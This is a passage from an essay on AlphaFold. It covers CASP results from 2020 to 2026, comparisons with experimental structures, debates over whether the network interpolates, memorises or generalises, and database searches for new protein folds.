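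AlphaFold 2 was itself entered in the human category in 2020, because DeepMind submitted no server models and its staff were free to intervene. The prediction that Jumper and colleagues published for that year's largest target, a chain of 2,180 residues, comes from a later run without intervention. The network needed little help, though. On 3,144 newer PDB chains with no close template among the training structures, its median backbone error was 1.46 ångströms, measured over whole chains rather than single domains.

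The best of the other human groups in the table averaged 0.74, slightly above the best server's 0.70. The gap was larger within the Baker laboratory, whose human entry scored 0.61 on free-modelling targets and whose server scored 0.38, though some of that gap may come from newer programs and more computing time rather than human input. In one case in 2020, the Baker group's model scored 75.5 on GDT_TS and the average server scored 33.1, so a good human group could still do much better than a typical server on a single hard protein.

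But other groups added very little. Kinch and colleagues found two servers among the seven best groups on the hard targets. For the membrane protein Af1503, 12 of the 20 highest-ranking groups submitted the output of the same public server, run by the Chinese company Tencent, sometimes with minor changes.

The closest thing to people folding proteins by eye is Foldit, an online game in which players pull and twist a protein on the screen to raise its score. In 2011 Foldit players built a model of an enzyme from a monkey virus that was good enough for crystallographers to solve a structure they had failed to solve for more than ten years. The players' ordinary results were weaker. According to the Foldit Wiki, a fan site that reproduces CASP's scores, the fifth-best Foldit player on one target from the 2010 round reached a GDT_TS of 42 and came 265th of 369 worldwide. The best human group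 scored 66.0 and the best server 66.2. On another target, the wiki gives 70.5 for the best human group and 66.4 for the best server. Two proteins are far too few to set a baseline, and Foldit players have software tools too, but the scores suggest that experts and servers were already roughly level ten years before AlphaFold 2.

A person working out a protein's structure from its sequence with only a pencil would presumably do no better than chance on most proteins. Even with the tools of 1994, the free-modelling predictions in the first CASP were essentially random, as Lupas and colleagues recall. Beating an unaided person is therefore an easy test, which a pocket calculator also passes at long division. A more informative comparison is with experts who could use any software except AlphaFold, and AlphaFold 2 clearly outperformed them in 2020.

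Lupas and colleagues go further, fearing that the problem was too hard for the human mind to solve. They argue that decades of work by highly trained people produced the data, but the breakthrough needed networks that could analyse non-linear correlations. They conclude that people will have to get used to machines with "capabilities beyond our biological range."

AlphaFold seems superhuman at carrying out the prediction. Nobody could do the network's arithmetic by hand, and nobody has written down a rule that a person could apply instead. It is less convincing to call the discovery of the method superhuman, since people designed AlphaFold 2, and by 2021 the Baker group had reported similar accuracy with a network of its own.

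### The rounds of 2022, 2024 and 2026

DeepMind did not enter the 2022 round, but many of its competitors used AlphaFold 2. According to *Tertiary structure assessment at CASP15* (2023), no group stood out for single proteins, and most of the best groups used AlphaFold 2 in some way. Many concentrated on building deeper alignments, which helped with some of the hardest targets. UM-TBM had a clear lead in a separate test of how the domains of a chain are positioned relative to each other. The Protein Structure Prediction Center's *Interdomain Predictions Analysis* lists its total as 35.5 over 20 targets and the runner-up's as 25.0.

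By 2024, unmodified AlphaFold was no longer near the top. The Protein Structure Prediction Center's *TS Analysis* for that round ranks entries by their total score over up to 74 domains. Yang-Server is first with 40.9, or 0.55 per domain. AF3-server, presumably the public AlphaFold 3 server, is 23rd with 26.4, or 0.36 per domain. The baseline entry for ColabFold, a fast public version of AlphaFold 2, is 42nd. That rank slightly understates its performance, because the entry covers only 59 domains and the missing ones count as zero. Its average per domain is 0.35, almost the same as AF3-server's.

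AlphaFold 2's average score per domain in 2020 was 2.65, almost five times that of the 2024 winner. The winner's lead shrank because the field caught up and there was little accuracy left to gain. *Practical outcomes from CASP16 for users in need of biomolecular structure prediction* (Abriata and Dal Peraro, 2025) considers single-protein prediction largely solved, with barely any room to improve the backbone. The assessors' paper, *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment*, agrees that gains since 2022 were very subtle. More groups outperformed ColabFold than before, which the paper attributes to growing skill in tuning AlphaFold 2 and to the spread of AlphaFold 3. Most groups were still poor at picking the best of their own models.

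The results of the next round came out at a meeting in Rome in late November 2026. In *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, a report for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, Mao and Yang (2026) write that a joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin took several first places. The team led on both the combined score and the accuracy of the overall structure for single proteins, and won categories for complexes. Its method, EnsembleFold, gathers extra evolutionary information, runs several prediction engines in parallel and then uses a quality check to choose among the candidate structures, the step that the 2024 assessors had singled out as weak.

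The information comes from the Tianjin centre, one of the winners, which is reporting its own result. The Protein Structure Prediction Center's *CASP17 in numbers* (2026) lists 269 registered groups, 99 of which submitted models in the single-structure category, but gives no ranking.

The later rounds affect what "superhuman" can mean now. In 2020, no team of experts could match AlphaFold 2. In 2024, 22 entries ranked above the AlphaFold 3 server, and many of the leading groups were building on AlphaFold. Experts who can use AlphaFold do somewhat better than AlphaFold alone. The best entry that year was a server, though, so people contributed to it by designing the program before the round began.

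### Predictions against experiments

CASP treats the experimental structure as the right answer, even if it contains mistakes. But two laboratories that determine the structure of the same protein won't report identical coordinates, since they may grow different crystals and interpret blurred data differently. To compare AlphaFold with experiment, we therefore need to know how much two good experiments typically disagree, and whether AlphaFold disagrees with experiment by more than that.

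The share of predictions that "match experiment" depends heavily on the threshold. Kryshtafovych and colleagues estimate from earlier rounds that a GDT_TS of about 90 is the most anyone should expect, given experimental error. In 2020 about two thirds of the 96 units had a model above 90, so they call those models competitive with experiment in the backbone. On Lupas and colleagues' rough scale, a model has to score above 95 to be as accurate as one built from experimental data, and AlphaFold 2's median of 92.4 falls a little short.

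Some of the remaining differences are probably the experiment's fault. Agreement with AlphaFold 2 was lower for crystal structures with poorer resolution, which is what one would expect if some of the error lay in the experimental structures. This is hard to prove, because the hardest targets also had the poorest data. Kryshtafovych and colleagues also report these cases:

- Among seven targets with small regions of disagreement, 64 of the 105 residues concerned lay near points where neighbouring molecules touch in the crystal. Those contacts can push the chain into a shape that it wouldn't take in a cell.
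- For one protein that a laboratory had studied by NMR, the best predictions fitted the distance measurements better than the laboratory's own structure did.
- A computed model helped experimenters to find and correct an error in one of the target structures, where they had matched the sequence to the wrong positions.

Such cases don't show that AlphaFold is generally more reliable than a laboratory. A crystal experiment produces a map of electron density, and a person or program then fits the atoms into it. In 2023, the crystallographer Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues compared AlphaFold's predictions more directly with experimental data by checking them against about a hundred such maps, prepared without relying on the published structures.

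Many of the predictions matched the experimental maps closely. But the median distance between a prediction and the published structure was about 1.0 ångström, compared with about 0.6 between two experimental structures of the same protein in different crystal forms. Even among residues with a pLDDT above 90, the highest confidence band, about one in ten was more than 2 ångströms out of place. Some confident predictions had domains at the wrong angle, or a backbone slightly distorted over its whole length. The team recommended treating predictions as very useful hypotheses and checking the details by experiment.

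This is compatible with the good results in CASP. According to the organisers, a GDT_TS of 90 corresponds to an error of roughly 1.5 ångströms across all residues, including those in loose loops. That isn't strictly comparable with Terwilliger's 0.6 ångströms, but it suggests that "competitive with experiment" allows more error than a careful repeat of the experiment would show.

The gap is also wider for side chains than for the backbone. Kinch and colleagues examined seven hard targets with high-quality experimental structures, using a version of GDT that scores side chains from 0 to 100. AlphaFold 2 averaged 62.6, more than twice the next best groups' 29.8 but still far below 100.

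Prediction and experiment can also do more together than either does alone, as they did for Af1503. During the 2020 round, the assessors saw extraordinary models from an anonymous entrant, group 427, which turned out to be AlphaFold 2. One assessor, Nick Grishin, remarked that "either this group is close to solving the folding problem or they cheated somehow." Lupas's laboratory had a good test because it still could not interpret its X-ray data for Af1503.

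Lupas's group had been stuck because an X-ray experiment records the strength of each scattered ray but loses its phase, meaning how the waves line up with each other. Without the phases, nobody can calculate the density map. Crystallographers can get approximate phases from a sufficiently accurate model of the protein, a technique called molecular replacement. AlphaFold 2's model, with a GDT_TS of about 80, let the group solve the structure readily. The next best models, at about 55, had the right overall shape but too many local errors. Nobody could have cheated on this test, because no one knew the structure beforehand. The group still needed the X-ray data to show that the prediction was right.

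### The label "superhuman narrow AI"

Morris and colleagues rank systems by the share of skilled people they outperform. They put AlphaFold in the highest category, for systems that outperform everyone, because it predicts a protein's structure from its sequence better than the world's top scientists.

AlphaFold was superhuman in 2020 in the sense that it predicted protein structures better overall than any human competitor, although rivals did better on a few targets. Nearly all the evidence for this compares it with teams of people running programs, and CASP has never measured what skilled people can do without software. Since 2022, the teams that CASP ranks have had access to AlphaFold themselves, so the claim that it outperforms all humans is true only of humans who don't use it.

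The comparison with earlier software shows how large the advance was, but it can't by itself justify the word "superhuman." Each new CASP winner had beaten the previous programs, and nobody called the 2010 winner superhuman for that reason.

AlphaFold is not superhuman compared with experiment, at least in accuracy. Scientists with a good crystal and enough time will usually get a more dependable structure than AlphaFold, especially for the side chains. AlphaFold is faster, and it can produce a detailed model of a protein that nobody has managed to crystallise. CASP's John Moult said in 2020 that AlphaFold had "largely solved" structure prediction. Randolph (2026) points out in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* that this describes success on one benchmark, not in structural biology as a whole.

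The comparison with human predictors matters most for the strong claim about self-set goals. Given a protein's sequence, AlphaFold 2 could predict structures that no expert could predict with any other tool, and it did so in pursuit of a fixed objective. A defender of the claim can still say that experimenters had, in a sense, already given it the answers, because its training structures resemble the ones it was asked to predict.

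## Whether AlphaFold interpolates, memorises or generalises

The objection that experimenters had already given AlphaFold its answers is too vague to test unless the critic says what AlphaFold does with its training structures and how to measure whether a new protein resembles them.

### Three claims and three distances

AlphaFold interpolates if its predictions are accurate only for proteins close to those in its training set. Consistently accurate predictions for distant proteins would show that it does more than interpolate. It generalises if its accuracy holds up for distant proteins, which would not be the case if, beyond some distance, it did no better than older methods. It memorises if it reproduces a training structure even where the input should produce a different one. Researchers can test for this by changing the input in a way that changes the real structure and checking whether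 the prediction changes too.

The verdict depends on how the researcher measures distance. There are three common measures:

- Sequence identity is the share of positions at which two aligned proteins have the same amino acid. Alkhouri, Jha and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of AlphaFold*, cite older surveys in which the backbones of proteins with 50% identity lay within about 1 ångström of each other, and those with 40% identity within about 2.5. If the training set contains a relative that close, a program can do well by copying it.
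- Fold class is a matter of shape. A protein may be far from the training set by sequence and close to it by fold.
- Alignment depth measures how much evidence about the protein the network receives, which is a different thing from how close the protein is to anything in the PDB.

AlphaFold 2 generalises well to proteins with low sequence identity to known structures, with low error on newer chains that lack a close template. However, its accuracy falls when the alignment is shallow, so it does not generalise well to proteins with few known related sequences.

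The dispute is mostly about whether AlphaFold can predict folds that are absent from its training data. A newly solved protein with an unfamiliar sequence usually has a known fold, so good results on new proteins don't answer the question. Testing this requires removing folds from the training data and retraining the network.

### OpenFold, retrained on part of the data

DeepMind released AlphaFold 2's weights and the code for running it, but not the code for training it. In *OpenFold*, Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues (2024) rebuilt the missing code and trained the same design from scratch on about 132,000 distinct PDB structures and about 270,000 structures that AlphaFold 2 had predicted. OpenFold matched AlphaFold 2's accuracy on nearly 200 newer proteins from CAMEO, an online service that continuously tests structure prediction.

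Full training took about 50,000 GPU hours, but the network reached about 90% of its final accuracy in the first 3% of that time. The team could therefore train many networks briefly, each on a different selection of the data.

One set of runs used random selections of between 1,000 and 17,000 protein chains. Self-distillation was left out because it would have used predictions from a network trained on all the data, which would have leaked information about the missing structures. With 10,000 chains, about 7.6% of the data, the network passed an lDDT of 0.81 (on a scale from 0 to 1) within 7,000 training steps. A network trained on all the data peaked at 0.83 after 20,000 steps. With 1,000 chains, the network reached 0.64. The first AlphaFold, trained on over 100,000 chains, had a median of 0.62 on different proteins in the 2018 CASP round.

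These were short runs, and a fully trained OpenFold reaches about 0.90 on CAMEO, so the 10,000 chains nearly matched the full set only at an early stage of training. A random selection still includes most of the common folds, so these runs test how much data the network needs more than how far it can generalise beyond that data.

To test how well the model predicts proteins unlike those it was trained on, Ahdritz and colleagues used CATH, a hierarchical catalogue of protein domains. The broadest level, class, groups domains by whether they are mostly helix, mostly strand or a mixture. Below that, architecture describes how the helices and strands are arranged in space. Topology adds the order in which the chain connects them, so a topology is roughly a fold. The classified data covered 1,385 topologies and 42 architectures.

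The team picked 100 topologies at random, removed every chain associated with them from the training data, and kept one chain from each for testing. They trained networks on all the remaining topologies or on random fractions of them. They did much the same with architectures. No run used templates, so the networks could not copy a held-out shape from a template.

The network that trained on 5% of the topologies, about 2,000 chains, scored nearly 0.6 on topologies it had never encountered. A network that trained on a single architecture also peaked near 0.6 on held-out architectures. Because each experiment had its own test set, Ahdritz and colleagues scored all the networks again on CAMEO:

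| Training data kept | Mean lDDT on CAMEO |
|---|---|
| All topologies except the held-out ones | 0.806 |
| 50% of those topologies | 0.786 |
| 10% of those topologies | 0.678 |
| 5% of those topologies | 0.567 |
| All architectures except the held-out ones | 0.795 |
| 50% of those architectures | 0.763 |
| 10% of those architectures | 0.627 |
| 5% of those architectures | 0.586 |
| Mostly helical domains only | 0.689 |
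| Mostly strand domains only | 0.713 |

Removing half the topologies lowered the score by only 0.02. A system that could only reproduce folds from its training data should have had a much larger drop. Even the score of 0.567 is well above the 0.30 to 0.35 reached by training runs that got stuck before the network learned to fold proteins.

The network still interpolates to some extent. Training on the 2,000 chains from 5% of the topologies gave a lower score than training on 1,000 chains picked at random (0.567 against 0.64), and about 6,400 chains from 10% of the topologies gave a lower score than 5,000 random ones. A varied training set helped more than a larger but less varied one, which suggests that a protein is easier to predict when the training data includes similar folds.

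In their most severe test, Ahdritz and colleagues separated helices from strands. They trained one network on 15,400 chains with mostly helical domains and another on 21,100 chains with mostly strand domains. Both scored above 0.7 on domains that contain plenty of each. They also examined two proteins in detail. On Lsi1, a rice channel made almost entirely of helices, the helix-trained network was accurate, while the strand-trained one aligned the helices poorly and added a sheet that isn't there. On TMED1, a human protein rich in strands, the helix-trained network failed to form proper sheets and put a small helix in the wrong place. Neither network failed completely. Where Lsi1 has short strands, the helix-trained network got roughly the right path for the chain, but not precisely enough for the standard software to recognise a strand. Each training set contained a few examples of the other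 kind of element, so neither network had to predict helices or strands without any examples to learn from.

A prediction with an lDDT of 0.6 can also have the wrong overall fold, because lDDT measures only local accuracy. Ahdritz and colleagues found that a less diverse training set reduced global accuracy more than local accuracy.

The order in which the network learns may explain this. After 1,000 training steps, its predictions for pieces ten residues long had an average GDT_TS above 50, while those for whole proteins were still below 10. By step 3,000 the averages were about 90 and 70. Ahdritz and colleagues conclude that the network learns mainly from local patterns, such as fragments and single helices, and much less from whole folds. Different folds may share many of the same pieces, so a protein can have a fold unlike any in the training set even though its pieces closely resemble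 parts of many training structures. Whether AlphaFold interpolates or generalises then depends on the size of the piece being compared.

### The energy-function hypothesis

According to Anfinsen's hypothesis, a protein settles into its lowest-energy shape. A network that had learned to estimate how well any shape suits any sequence could in principle judge shapes unlike those in its training data. Roney and Ovchinnikov (2022), in *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold*, argue that AlphaFold 2 learned to make such an estimate. On their account, the alignment solves Levinthal's problem of where to search by starting the network near the lowest-energy shape, and the later layers then move closer to it.

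They use "energy" loosely to mean a function whose value is best near the true structure and roughly tracks how likely a sequence is to take a given shape. They do not claim that the network computes thermodynamic free energy.

To test the idea, they took the alignment away and asked whether AlphaFold 2 could still tell good structures from bad ones:

1. They gave the network a protein's sequence with no alignment.
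2. They supplied a candidate structure, called a decoy, in the slot meant for a template. They blanked out the decoy's amino acids and stripped most of its side chains, because the network was overconfident when the decoy carried a sequence similar to the target's.
3. They multiplied the network's pLDDT, its pTM, and the TM-score between the decoy and the structure the network produced.
4. They ranked the decoys by this product and compared the ranking with the decoys' real quality.

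The test covered 133 proteins, each with thousands of decoys. AlphaFold 2's ranking of the decoys had an average rank correlation of 0.925 with their real quality, where 1 would mean a perfect ordering. DeepAccNet, a leading neural network built for this task, reached 0.831, and the human-designed energy function of Rosetta, a long-established modelling program, reached 0.760. Although AlphaFold 2 could recognise good structures for these proteins, it could not find them without an alignment or template. Its own predictions then had an average TM-score of only 0.408, too low to count as the right fold.

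AlphaFold 2 may have trained on some of those 133 proteins, which would make the result less impressive. Roney and Ovchinnikov therefore repeated the test on proteins from the 2020 CASP round, whose structures were released after the training cut-off. The decoys were the 150 most accurate server models for each protein. AlphaFold 2's score picked better models than any ranking method entered in the round.

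They also made the network search for structures by linking two copies of AlphaFold 2, one that proposed structures and one that scored them, and repeatedly adjusting the first to raise the second's score. Compared with an ordinary run without an alignment, this raised the TM-score by more than 0.1 for 50 of 123 proteins. On others it got stuck on poor structures with low scores. The gains fit the idea that, without an alignment, AlphaFold 2 fails more at searching for structures than at judging them.

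*Exploring kinase DFG loop conformational stability with AlphaFold2-RAVE* (2023) accepts that Roney and Ovchinnikov have significant evidence that AlphaFold 2 learned an energy function, but its results limit what "energy" can mean. Thinning the alignment made AlphaFold 2 produce several shapes for one protein, but some were physically implausible, and the mixture did not follow any physically reasonable distribution. A true energy function would determine how often each shape occurs.

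Ranking is also easier when the decoys differ a lot. For the 2024 CASP round, one group supplied several thousand models per target, and other groups had to pick the five most accurate. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, an overview of the round, reports that many of the more successful methods relied on AlphaFold-style pLDDT. The best methods that did not use pLDDT also did well on single proteins, typically choosing a model only about 0.05 lDDT worse than the best available.

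The energy hypothesis and OpenFold's held-out experiments support each other less than they seem to. Ahdritz and colleagues found that OpenFold is slow to learn how to rank decoys, and that the networks in their short runs handled unfamiliar folds without having acquired the fully trained network's energy function. Roney and Ovchinnikov worked with a network trained on the full range of PDB folds, so their results don't show whether it could rank decoys as well for a kind of fold missing from its training data.

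### The pattern-matching critique

Skolnick, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *AlphaFold 2*, give a more deflationary explanation, calling the system a very sophisticated fold-recognition algorithm. Fold recognition is an older technique in which a program compares a sequence with a library of known folds and picks the one that fits best. Skolnick and colleagues hold that the PDB's library of single-domain structures is complete. If so, it already contains the right fold for any new domain, and a program only has to identify that fold and adjust the details. They add that AlphaFold 2 learned how side chains rearrange locally as they pack together.

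This would be a simple explanation of the results on free-modelling targets. The lack of a usable template may only mean that older programs failed to detect a similar shape in the archive, and AlphaFold 2 could have succeeded by finding it.

OpenFold lost little accuracy when half the topologies were missing from its training data, which is evidence against the claim that the design needs a complete library. But this doesn't rule out that DeepMind's own AlphaFold 2, which had the whole library, relies heavily on it, since a network that can do without the library may still use it when it is available.

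The completeness of the PDB also makes it hard to test whether AlphaFold generalises to new folds. If the archive contains nearly all of nature's single-domain folds, almost every natural domain has a fold similar to one in the training data, so few new structures could provide the test.

In the best-known critique, *Current structure predictors are not learning the physics of protein folding*, Outeiral, Nissley and Deane (2022) asked whether the intermediate structures that prediction programs pass through resemble the steps by which real proteins fold. They collected laboratory data on 170 proteins. DeepMind gave them the intermediate structures that AlphaFold 2 produced for each protein without templates, and they generated their own with seven other programs.

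They first tried to tell which proteins fold in a single step and which pass through a stable intermediate. AlphaFold 2's intermediate structures gave an accuracy of 61%, against 50% for a coin toss. A simple formula using only chain length scored 66%. They then tried to predict how fast proteins fold, using 79 that fold in one step. With one run per protein, AlphaFold 2's correlation was −0.23, which is in the right direction but too uncertain to establish anything. Lastly, they compared AlphaFold 2's intermediate structures with laboratory data for nine proteins. For seven, the overlap was about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is very poor. Many of the intermediate structures also had atoms overlapping impossibly.

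These are good reasons to doubt that AlphaFold 2 has learned how proteins fold, but much weaker reasons to doubt that it has learned which final shapes are stable. Its training loss doesn't reward a realistic folding path, and it starts with all the residues at one point, which no real protein does. Outeiral and colleagues accept that the programs may model the energy landscape well around its lowest point while missing the other valleys, and Roney and Ovchinnikov claim little more than that. The disagreement is largely about explaining how proteins fold, whereas AlphaFold was built to predict their structures.

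### Tests with altered sequences

The most direct way to look for memorisation is to change a protein's sequence and check whether the predicted structure changes as the real one would. Researchers have tried this with single mutations that unfold a protein and with small sets of changes that should make little difference.

Many mutations weaken a protein, some so much that it no longer folds. AlphaFold 2 tends to return the normal folded shape anyway. *Rosetta Energy Analysis of AlphaFold2 models* disputes how much this counts against AlphaFold 2. It disagrees with an earlier study that expected AlphaFold 2 not to produce a folded structure for mutants that experiments had found to be unfolded or disordered. The paper distinguishes mutations that distort a protein's shape from those that change only the energy needed to unfold it. Its example is lysozyme from the virus T4, an enzyme for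 which laboratories have measured the structure and stability of many mutants. Even drastic mutations often leave this protein's shape intact.

The objective DeepMind chose explains the behaviour fairly well. A protein that doesn't fold leaves no ordered structure to deposit in the PDB, so the network had no training examples where the right answer was an unfolded protein. Its output for a mutant that can't fold is better read as the shape the protein would have if it did fold.

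*Unmasking AlphaFold to integrate experiments and predictions in multimeric complexes* states that AlphaFold cannot predict how single mutations affect stability, and suggests a further reason. Changing one letter of the target sequence leaves the alignment virtually identical, so the network receives almost the same evidence. This can also affect predictions of shape. In the enzyme isocyanide hydratase, replacing the amino acid at position 183 rearranges loops where two copies of the protein meet.

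AlphaFold's insensitivity to mutations is a real failure but weak evidence of memorisation. A network that had memorised the normal structure would return it for the mutant, but so would one that had learned a perfectly general rule for reading alignments, because the mutant's alignment is nearly the same as the normal protein's. The failure is stronger evidence against a strong form of the energy hypothesis, because a good estimate of how likely a sequence is to take a shape should drop when a mutation makes that shape unstable. Proteins that switch between two folds and the way AlphaFold 3 places drugs in their binding pockets provide clearer evidence of memorisation.

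Alkhouri and colleagues report the opposite problem, that AlphaFold 2 reacts too strongly to small changes. They changed at most five residues in each of 111 human and viral proteins connected with COVID-19. To keep the altered sequences biologically similar, they used BLOSUM62, a table of how readily one amino acid replaces another in related proteins. For each protein they ran AlphaFold 2 on 20 random variants and kept the one whose predicted structure differed most from the original prediction. On average, the two predictions were 14.8 ångströms apart and had a similarity score (GDT_TS) of only about 35. The network's average confidence hardly changed.

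An earlier study, *Protein Folding Neural Networks Are Not Robust* (2021), had found the same weakness in RoseTTAFold, the Baker laboratory's network. RoseTTAFold's predictions moved by 0.1 to 34 ångströms.

These results call for caution because Alkhouri and colleagues compared predictions with other predictions, and nobody had determined the structures of the altered proteins. Keeping only the worst of 20 variants also exaggerates the typical effect. For the antigen protein HLA-A, the worst variant had a GDT_TS of 48, while the average was 68. Both measures also rely on a single overlay, so a floppy tail or a shifted domain can ruin the score. This may partly explain why Alkhouri and colleagues found low scores at all levels of confidence.

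The two sets of results seem to conflict. If nearly identical alignments explain why single mutations change so little, five changes among several hundred residues should not change much either. Most likely, many of the unstable predictions were poorly determined to begin with. The RoseTTAFold study supports this explanation, since the more a prediction moved when its sequence changed, the further it tended to be from the experimental structure, with a correlation of 0.917. Sensitivity to small changes may therefore help identify an unreliable prediction, but it is poor evidence that AlphaFold's accurate predictions are fragile.

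### What the alignment adds to each prediction

The alignment that AlphaFold 2 receives for a new protein complicates all these tests. It usually contains a lot of information about the protein's shape that is not in the PDB, whereas "interpolation" suggests that the answer comes from the training data, like a value estimated between two known points on a graph.

AlphaFold 2 can be compared to a chemist's measuring instrument. The chemist calibrates the instrument on samples of known concentration, draws a curve, and then measures an unknown sample. Reading the result off the curve is interpolation, but the result is still new information because it depends on a measurement of the new sample. Similarly, AlphaFold 2 learned from the PDB how patterns in alignments correspond to shapes, and each new alignment acts as a new measurement, made up of sequences that evolution produced and people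 determined.

Older coevolution methods had already shown how much an alignment can reveal about a protein's shape. In 2011, *Protein 3D Structure Computed from Evolutionary Sequence Variation* reported reasonably accurate structures for 15 proteins from different fold classes. The method took less than an hour on an ordinary laptop for a medium-sized protein.

This changes how to interpret OpenFold's held-out runs. Ahdritz and colleagues removed the structures of whole families of folds, but the network still received alignments for the test proteins, and those alignments contained strong hints about the missing shapes. They themselves say that the network learns how alignments relate to structures, rather than how sequences do, and that nobody has shown the design works for problems without a coevolutionary signal.

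The dependence on alignments has outlasted AlphaFold 2. Newer networks such as ESMFold replace the alignment with a language model trained on protein sequences. They are faster and simpler to use, but according to *Classifying Metamorphic versus Single-Fold Proteins with Statistical Learning and AlphaFold2* (2025), they have not reached AlphaFold 2's accuracy. AlphaFold 3 still uses alignments. *Auto-Research Agent on MSA Organization to Improve Protein-Protein Complex Structure Prediction* (2026) describes an AI agent that rebuilds the alignment separately for each target, because a sparse, redundant or incomplete alignment can limit the accuracy of such models. The agent uses the predictor's confidence scores as feedback, but it also inspects the alignment and the structure directly, since optimising the scores alone could exploit errors in them.

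For a protein with a deep alignment, then, part of the answer came from sequences that nobody had yet turned into a structure, rather than from the PDB, though how large a part is still disputed. *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction* (2026) argues, from proteins that take two folds, that AlphaFold depends more on structures that were common in its training data than on any general ability to infer structure from coevolution. Such proteins are unusual, and a method could fail on them and still interpret ordinary alignments well. But if the argument holds more widely, AlphaFold's accuracy on familiar folds owes more to the structures it was trained on than to the alignment for the protein being predicted.

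## Whether AlphaFold has found new folds

If AlphaFold had correctly predicted protein shapes that no one had seen in a laboratory, it would clearly be doing more than filling gaps between known structures. Several groups have searched the AlphaFold database, which holds predictions for more than 200 million proteins, and found thousands of candidates. How many of these are new folds depends partly on how a fold is defined, and any of the predictions may be wrong.

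### What counts as a new fold

A fold is new if no domain of known structure has it. To apply this definition, researchers have to decide where a domain begins and ends, which catalogue to compare it with, and how similar two domains must be to count as sharing a fold.

The main catalogues handle these decisions differently. CATH classifies domains by shape, and its curators often divide a protein into several compact units. SCOP's curators also consider whether a unit appears in other protein families, so a protein with two lobes might count as two familiar domains in CATH and one unfamiliar domain in SCOP. ECOD, the Evolutionary Classification of Protein Domains, groups domains mainly by ancestry. Its curators put domains that may share an ancestor in the same X-group, even if one has gained so many extra pieces that they no longer look alike. A domain with a new shape can therefore belong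 to an existing X-group.

Two domains are usually said to share a fold if their TM-score is above 0.5. This cut-off is arbitrary at the margin, because a domain whose closest known match scores 0.49 counts as new but is practically the same case as one whose match scores 0.51. The result also depends on which library the domain is compared with. *Protein Language Models Spawn New-to-Nature Structures*, a chapter of a Caltech thesis, describes 916 computer-generated shapes that had no match above 0.5 in CATH. Only 762 of them were still new after a comparison with the AlphaFold database.

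### Why new folds had become rare

Laboratories determine many structures each year, but they now rarely find a new fold, as *Inventing Novel Protein Folds* (Koga and Tatsumi-Koga, 2024) notes. One reason is that evolution reuses folds heavily. *Exploring structural diversity across the protein universe with The Encyclopedia of Domains* (Lau, Bordin and colleagues, 2024) found that 61% of the folds in CATH occur in all the main branches of life.

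New folds may also have been rare in the PDB because it samples nature unevenly. Laboratories have struggled with proteins that sit in cell membranes, for example, and the archive seems to cover several groups of bacteria poorly. The rarity of new folds could therefore mean that few were left to find, or that experimenters were looking in the wrong places. AlphaFold can help tell these explanations apart because it needs only a protein's sequence, whether or not the protein forms crystals.

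### Three searches of the predictions

Barrio-Hernandez, Yeo and colleagues (2023), in *Clustering predicted structures at the scale of the known protein universe*, sorted the whole database by shape. Comparing all 214 million structures with each other would have taken about ten years on a 64-core computer, so they took a shortcut:

1. They grouped proteins with at least 50% of their sequence in common, which gave 52 million groups, and kept the model with the highest pLDDT from each.
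2. They converted each model into a string of letters that describe how each residue sits relative to nearby ones, so that a fast text-matching method could compare shapes.
3. They put two proteins in the same cluster if the match covered at least 90% of both and had an E-value below 0.01. The E-value is the number of equally good matches that a search would produce by chance.

The clustering took a little over five days. Removing protein fragments left 2.30 million clusters with at least two members and 13.0 million proteins that matched no others.

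They then looked for clusters unlike anything known. They removed the roughly 49% of the 2.30 million clusters that at least partly resembled a structure in the PDB, along with any that matched Pfam, a catalogue of protein families, or had an existing family label. The remaining 711,705 "dark" clusters make up 31% of the clusters but only 4% of the proteins in the database.

A dark cluster may be a new fold, a distant version of a known fold that the fast search missed, or a wrong prediction. The team probably also discarded some new domains that were attached to familiar ones, because it excluded any cluster with even a partial match.

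Durairaj, Pereira and colleagues looked for unusual structures rather than unmatched ones. In their 2022 preprint, *What is hidden in the darkness?*, they cut each structure into small overlapping pieces, assigned each piece to one of 1,024 types, and treated the protein as a document made of these "words." They trained an outlier detector on the PDB and ran it on about 1.07 million confident AlphaFold models. According to *Large scale clustering of AlphaFold2 3D models shines light on the structure and function of proteins*, a later study by the group, published in 2023, reported about 700,000 structural outliers. One was a new shape that they called the β-flower. An outlier is only unusual compared with the PDB, so 700,000 is not a count of new folds. In the preprint, they warned that outliers might be either new folds or quirks of AlphaFold.

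Lau and colleagues searched most directly for new folds, because they compared domains instead of whole proteins. They ran three programs that divide a protein into domains and kept the domains on which at least two programs agreed. The resulting Encyclopedia of Domains has nearly 365 million entries. After they set duplicates aside, almost 80% of the domains belonged to a cluster with a match in CATH. About 41 million clusters had no match. Lau and colleagues thought these could be new folds, very distant relatives of known domains, or wrong models.

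Quality filters, further clustering and another search of known structures reduced the 41 million to 13,860 candidates. Of these, 6,433 were highly symmetrical domains, such as a propeller with eleven blades, which Lau and colleagues listed separately because they consist of repeats of a smaller unit. That left 7,427 candidates for new folds, mostly from bacteria. Lau and colleagues accept that no exact boundary separates a new fold from a very divergent example of an old one, so they also ranked the candidates by novelty.

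Some of the predictions have indirect support. A separate program, working from sequence alone, assigned a likely function to 18% of the 7,427. Many of the domains it labelled as zinc-binding have four cysteine and histidine residues arranged around a point, as in real zinc-binding proteins. This suggests that AlphaFold got that part of the structure right, but it is weaker evidence that the whole fold is correct.

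### The re-examination of the Encyclopedia's candidates

Pei, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Using evolutionary context to classify difficult protein folds*, checked the 7,427 candidates with a program called DPAM. It uses AlphaFold's PAE to help decide where domains begin and end. It then searches for relatives by sequence as well as by shape, with slower but more sensitive tools than those behind the Encyclopedia. DPAM found 8,044 domains that overlapped substantially with the candidates:

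| DPAM's verdict | Domains | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confidently assigned to a known ECOD group | 2,490 | 31% |
| Not assigned to any group | 4,820 | 60% |
| Part of a longer known domain | 401 | 5% |
| Too simple to classify | 333 | 4% |

Pei and colleagues conclude that many of the candidates are distant relatives of known domains. About 60% of the 2,490 assigned domains also had a strong sequence match to a known protein, so those assignments aren't based on shape alone.

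DPAM often placed domain boundaries in different places, so the two lists don't match one to one, and subtracting 2,490 from 7,427 doesn't show how many are new. Only 432 of the 2,490 covered nearly the same stretch of protein as the candidate. In another 888 cases, the candidate was a smaller piece of a larger domain that DPAM recognised.

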